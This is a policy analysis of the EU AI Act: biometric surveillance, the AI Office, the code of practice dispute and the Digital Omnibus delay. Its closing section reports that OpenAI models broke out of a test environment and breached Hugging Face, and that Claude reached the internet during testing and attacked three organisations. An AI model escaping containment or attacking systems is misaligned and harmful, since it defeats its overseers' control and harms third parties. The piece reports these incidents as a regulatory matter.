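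In Amnesty International's *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act*, adviser Mher Hakobyan said that no safeguards could prevent the harm that facial recognition does to human rights, and that Parliament had given in to the governments. He also criticised the Act for not banning European companies from exporting systems that they could not sell at home.

The joint account suggests that Lagodinsky stood somewhere between these critics and the deal's defenders. The three Greens attributed the compromise to resistance from the governments and promised to oppose live facial recognition even where the Act permits it. They argued that fundamental rights still prohibit biometric mass surveillance, and that opponents should challenge any national law allowing live recognition in court. They wrote that "some" feared governments would use the Act's conditions as an "instruction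 manual". Breyer plainly had that fear, but the word "some" suggests that at least one of his co-authors was less sure. The text does not show whether that was Lagodinsky.

The fear had some basis. According to a Euronews opinion piece, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023), Serbia's government had twice tried to use the exceptions in the Commission's draft to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras with facial recognition.

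### Germany since 2025

The three Greens knew of no national law in Europe that allowed live facial recognition when they wrote their account. In summer 2025, the state of Hesse introduced it around Frankfurt's main station. Vogtschmidt and colleagues describe this as the first regular use in Germany.

The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, then passed a federal law, first in July 2026 with the votes of the governing coalition, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). It had to vote again on 25 September because the law needed a majority of all members, not just of those present. In the second vote, 322 members voted in favour, 134 voted against and 118 abstained. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, also approved the law. According to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026), the Federal Police may now use live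 facial recognition at railway stations and other places in its charge when there is a particular danger. Once again the example in the debate was an abducted child. The Act requires a national law of this kind before the police may start using the technology, and Lagodinsky and his colleagues had said opponents should challenge such laws in court.

The government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, also wanted to let the police search the internet for a suspect's face, but this plan conflicted with a different ban. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, a rule that Parliament added in 2023. At a Bundestag hearing on 21 September 2026, the vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, Martina Link, welcomed being able to use outside services such as the face search engine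 PimEyes, because the police would not have to collect the images themselves. Köver (2026) replied in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that these services break the same rule, so the police would be relying on someone else's violation.

The civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch had already called for the government to withdraw the bills. In its written opinion, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) judged that the bills violated EU law. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the Bundestag's research service largely agreed that such a search is impractical without a database, but it found possible ways around the ban. The ban covers faces but not voices or ways of walking, for example, and the Act does not apply to national security.

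German police are also testing software that looks for suspicious movements without identifying anyone. Mannheim has tried it since 2018 and Hamburg since 2023, but neither has been able to show that it works well enough, according to Digitale Gesellschaft's *Offener Brief zur Berliner Koalitionsverhandlung* (2026). Berlin's pilot project at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, would cost about €349,000 a year to run. Speakers at the 2022 event had wanted to ban behavioural analysis too, but Article 5 contains no general ban on it. While in opposition, the Greens and the Left challenged Berlin's new police law, including its rules on AI video surveillance, before the state's constitutional court. In December 2026 both parties were negotiating to form a government with the Social Democrats, and civil rights groups were urging them to end the project, according to Reuter's *CCC, Amnesty und Co. fordern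 Kurswechsel in Berlins Sicherheitspolitik* (2026).

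## The final vote, the code of practice and the delay of the Act

### The vote of March 2024

Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) records that, in the debate the afternoon before, Lagodinsky called the law weaker than the one Parliament had wanted but "much better, than no regulation at all". He regretted that it did not completely ban facial recognition or the observation of people's behaviour by AI. The gains he listed included "the regulation of foundational models", which his speech of June 2023 had not mentioned. He ended by asking for investment in European AI.

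He also told the plenary that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible. He, Kim van Sparrentak and Patrick Breyer signed a less confident account of the biometric compromise.

After the vote, Greens/EFA (2024) published separate comments by its two negotiators. Lagodinsky praised the bans and the fundamental rights assessments, said the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", and noted that AI used in migration would count as high-risk. Van Sparrentak again focused on the large models, saying that those behind ChatGPT and Gemini would have to be "fully tested before entering the EU". That makes the Act sound stricter than it is, because the provider does the testing and no authority has to approve a model before its release. She had been more critical in the plenary, where she regretted that the testing duty covered only the largest models and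 said she would keep fighting to extend it.

Svenja Hahn of Renew warned in the same debate that the law still contained bureaucracy and unclear rules, which large technology companies could handle more easily than small firms. Such complaints later helped to reopen the Act.

### The AI Office

Under the Act, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate models and demand information from their providers, whom the Commission can fine. There were doubts from the start about whether it had enough staff to do this. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the Act, and called for more than 200. The European Commission later put the total at more than 125, including administrative assistants. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed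 the hiring problems on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from every member state. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Commission announced 38 more people in July 2026.

The number of people who can judge whether a company has tested its newest model properly matters more than the total. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* described the unit for systemic-risk models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. It cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

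Lagodinsky did not mention the AI Office in his speech or press comment of March 2024. In November 2025 his group, Greens/EFA, called for an independent Digital Enforcement Agency in *Digital Omnibus* (2025). The AI Office lacks this independence because it belongs to the Commission, which also has to manage trade relations with the United States, where most of the largest providers are based. Lagodinsky himself intervened over a document that the Office was preparing.

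### The letter of March 2025

The Act describes the duties of model makers in general terms, and the code of practice turns them into steps a company can follow. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. If the code leaves out a risk, a company has much less reason to look for it.

Under the first draft of the code, providers were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second draft replaced this with large-scale manipulation that endangers fundamental rights or democratic values, such as interference in elections. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. In the third, published in March 2025, risks to democracy and fundamental rights appeared only on a list "for potential consideration". Fortune reported that the official summary of changes described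 them as additional risks that providers "may choose to assess". It also published the protest that followed.

On 25 March eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Lagodinsky signed, as did the rapporteur Brando Benifei, van Sparrentak, Hahn, Axel Voss of the EPP, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council during Spain's presidency. Artigas's signature strengthened the letter because Parliament's negotiators could not speak for the governments' intentions. The signatories wrote that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

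The signatories relied mainly on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk and names fundamental rights and "the society as a whole" alongside public health, safety and public security. They also cited Article 1, which makes protecting fundamental rights and democracy part of the Act's purpose, and recital 110 in the preamble, which gives discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the upper tier. The signatories argued that the provider of a model in that tier must deal with all the systemic risks the model poses. In their view, the drafters had used the test for selecting models to select risks as well.

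The signatories had a good case, but the wording of the Act is less clear than they suggested. Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase that the letter leaves out. A small model can also discriminate against job applicants, so a provider could argue that discrimination isn't specific to the most capable models. Recital 110 supports the signatories, but a recital only helps interpret the articles and cannot create a duty.

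The letter also cites rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislator may set the essential rules on a subject. These rulings are less relevant, because a code of practice is not binding and Article 55 would have applied in full whatever the code contained. The practical danger was that the AI Office would have struggled to fine a company for skipping an assessment that was optional under a code approved by the Commission.

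### Was the third draft reasonable?

A provider could defend the third draft by arguing that a code has to be workable. Testers can check whether a model helps people build biological weapons by asking it for specific steps and having biologists grade the answers. A risk to democracy is much harder to test for in a laboratory, because it depends on who uses the model, in which election, and what voters already believe. A duty to assess that risk might produce long reports without making models much safer. An overly demanding code could also discourage companies from signing. Meta refused to sign even the final version, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

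These are good reasons to ask for modest, clearly described tests, but not to make the whole assessment optional. When the legislators put harm to fundamental rights in the definition, they knew it was hard to measure, and the first two drafts had included it. Benifei suspected politics had played a part. He told Fortune there was pressure from the United States, and that giving in would never satisfy the Trump administration. But he had met the Office's experts on the day of the letter and thought they might still reverse the changes.

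The final code of July 2025 partly met the objection. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the code lists discrimination and democratic processes among its examples. A company can therefore no longer ignore discrimination, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it need not assess the matter further.

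Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”* reported that Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara welcomed the result as a compromise but worried about how it would work in practice. McNeil reported that when enforcement began a year later, the Commission listed "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the four named in the code. This is closer than the third draft to what Lagodinsky and the others had asked for, though much depends on how readily the Office accepts a company's conclusion that it found nothing.

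### Stopping the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but on 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules and leave the duties for makers of general-purpose models in place.

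A Commission official said at the briefing that "simplification is not deregulation", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called the plan "deregulate to accelerate". Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported his warning that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing.

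The best argument for delay was that the technical standards did not exist. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For instance, the training data must be suitable, and people must be able to oversee the system. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such requirements into specifications, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August. The two bodies published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to Parliament's research service. Without the delay, a small firm selling recruitment software would have had to work out for itself what the law required and prove that it had complied.

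By early March 2026, Parliament's shadow rapporteurs for the Omnibus were also seeking a delay, as Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported. Later that month, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in case the standards came late. Members preferred fixed dates for legal certainty, according to Parliament's press release. They also wanted lighter duties for products that other EU laws already covered, such as medical devices and toys, and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

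### What Lagodinsky objected to

Van Sparrentak negotiated the Omnibus for the Greens in the internal market committee, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate, held the civil liberties committee seat that Lagodinsky had held for the original Act. Lagodinsky did not negotiate the Omnibus, but he gave his view to Soares (2026) for *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, objecting mainly to a side effect of the delay.

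Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start does not have to meet them unless its maker changes it significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. Lagodinsky called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot", and said the delay gave companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early, especially riskier systems, because those carry the most duties. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act's negotiations, gave the example of a hiring system, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely if its maker releases it before December 2027.

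The loophole was already in the Act that Lagodinsky had negotiated and defended, but the Omnibus's delay gives companies another 16 months to use it. A firm that keeps rebuilding its software will eventually make a change large enough to bring it under the rules, while one that sells the same tool for ten years may never have to comply. His criticism is hard to answer by pointing to the missing standards, which explain why companies need more time but not why systems released in that time should remain exempt once the standards exist. The legislators could have given older systems a later deadline, as the Act does for public authorities.

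Lagodinsky also called it "very dangerous" to move AI rules into laws for particular products, because existing product laws have no safeguards specific to AI. Industry groups argued that a manufacturer should not have to satisfy two laws for one machine. He replied that a company active in several sectors would face different requirements in each if the rules were moved. McNamara, who led the negotiations for Parliament, agreed that overlapping rules were hard for companies but feared that the change would delay standards and amount to deregulation.

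### From the failed talks to the final text

The talks that failed in late April, after twelve hours, centred on this issue. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), van Sparrentak called the outcome a "German EPP coup" and accused the EPP of risking legal chaos for the sake of technology lobbyists and a handful of German companies. Gregorová said that the EPP and part of Renew had put industry's wish for exemptions above everything else. These statements came from one side in a negotiation, and were easier for the Greens to make than in 2023, when their party was governing in Germany. The press release has no comment from Lagodinsky.

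Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine more hours of talks, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lagodinsky's remarks in April do not show how he voted, because a member could dislike the loophole and still prefer delaying the rules to applying them without standards. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to Forkast, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

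| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
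| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also postpones the Act's conditions for police searches of recorded footage for a suspect's face. These conditions are part of the high-risk rules, so they will not apply until December 2027.

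The final text moved machinery from the Act's ordinary high-risk rules to machinery law, which must ensure an equivalent level of health and safety. It also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so an AI function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger anyone.

The AI Office gained powers and now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. If a model developer sells its own chatbot, the Office supervises both the model and the chatbot, but if an unrelated firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the tool. The Office may carry out inspections remotely or on site. The Commission must give it adequate staff and money, though the text doesn't specify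 how much of either.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, had urged Parliament to reject the deal. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it argued that the Commission should have finished the standards and supported enforcement instead of reopening the law without a proper impact assessment. EDRi said this would teach companies that they could fight a rule again before it applied. It also objected that machinery law protects workers from injury but was not designed for software that sets their pace or monitors them. EDRi counted it as a success that companies that decide their own system is not high-risk must still register it in a public database, a requirement the Commission had wanted to abolish, although they now have to disclose less.

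Some critics thought the Omnibus had done too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo and EDRi want opposite things from the law, but both doubt that delaying it will fix it. The standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards by October 2026, which gives some support to that doubt.

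### The first enforcement case

The Commission's power to fine model makers began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, asking among other things whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

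*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Lawyers disagree, Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The companies can rely on the exemption, while the Commission could argue that they failed to assess a risk they were obliged to consider. It may matter whether the models were on the market at the time.

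The case is about cyber attacks and loss of control, two of the risks that every signatory of the code must assess. It is therefore unlikely to settle how thoroughly a provider must look for the risks to rights and democracy that Lagodinsky and the other negotiators wrote about in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, in early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open against both companies that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.
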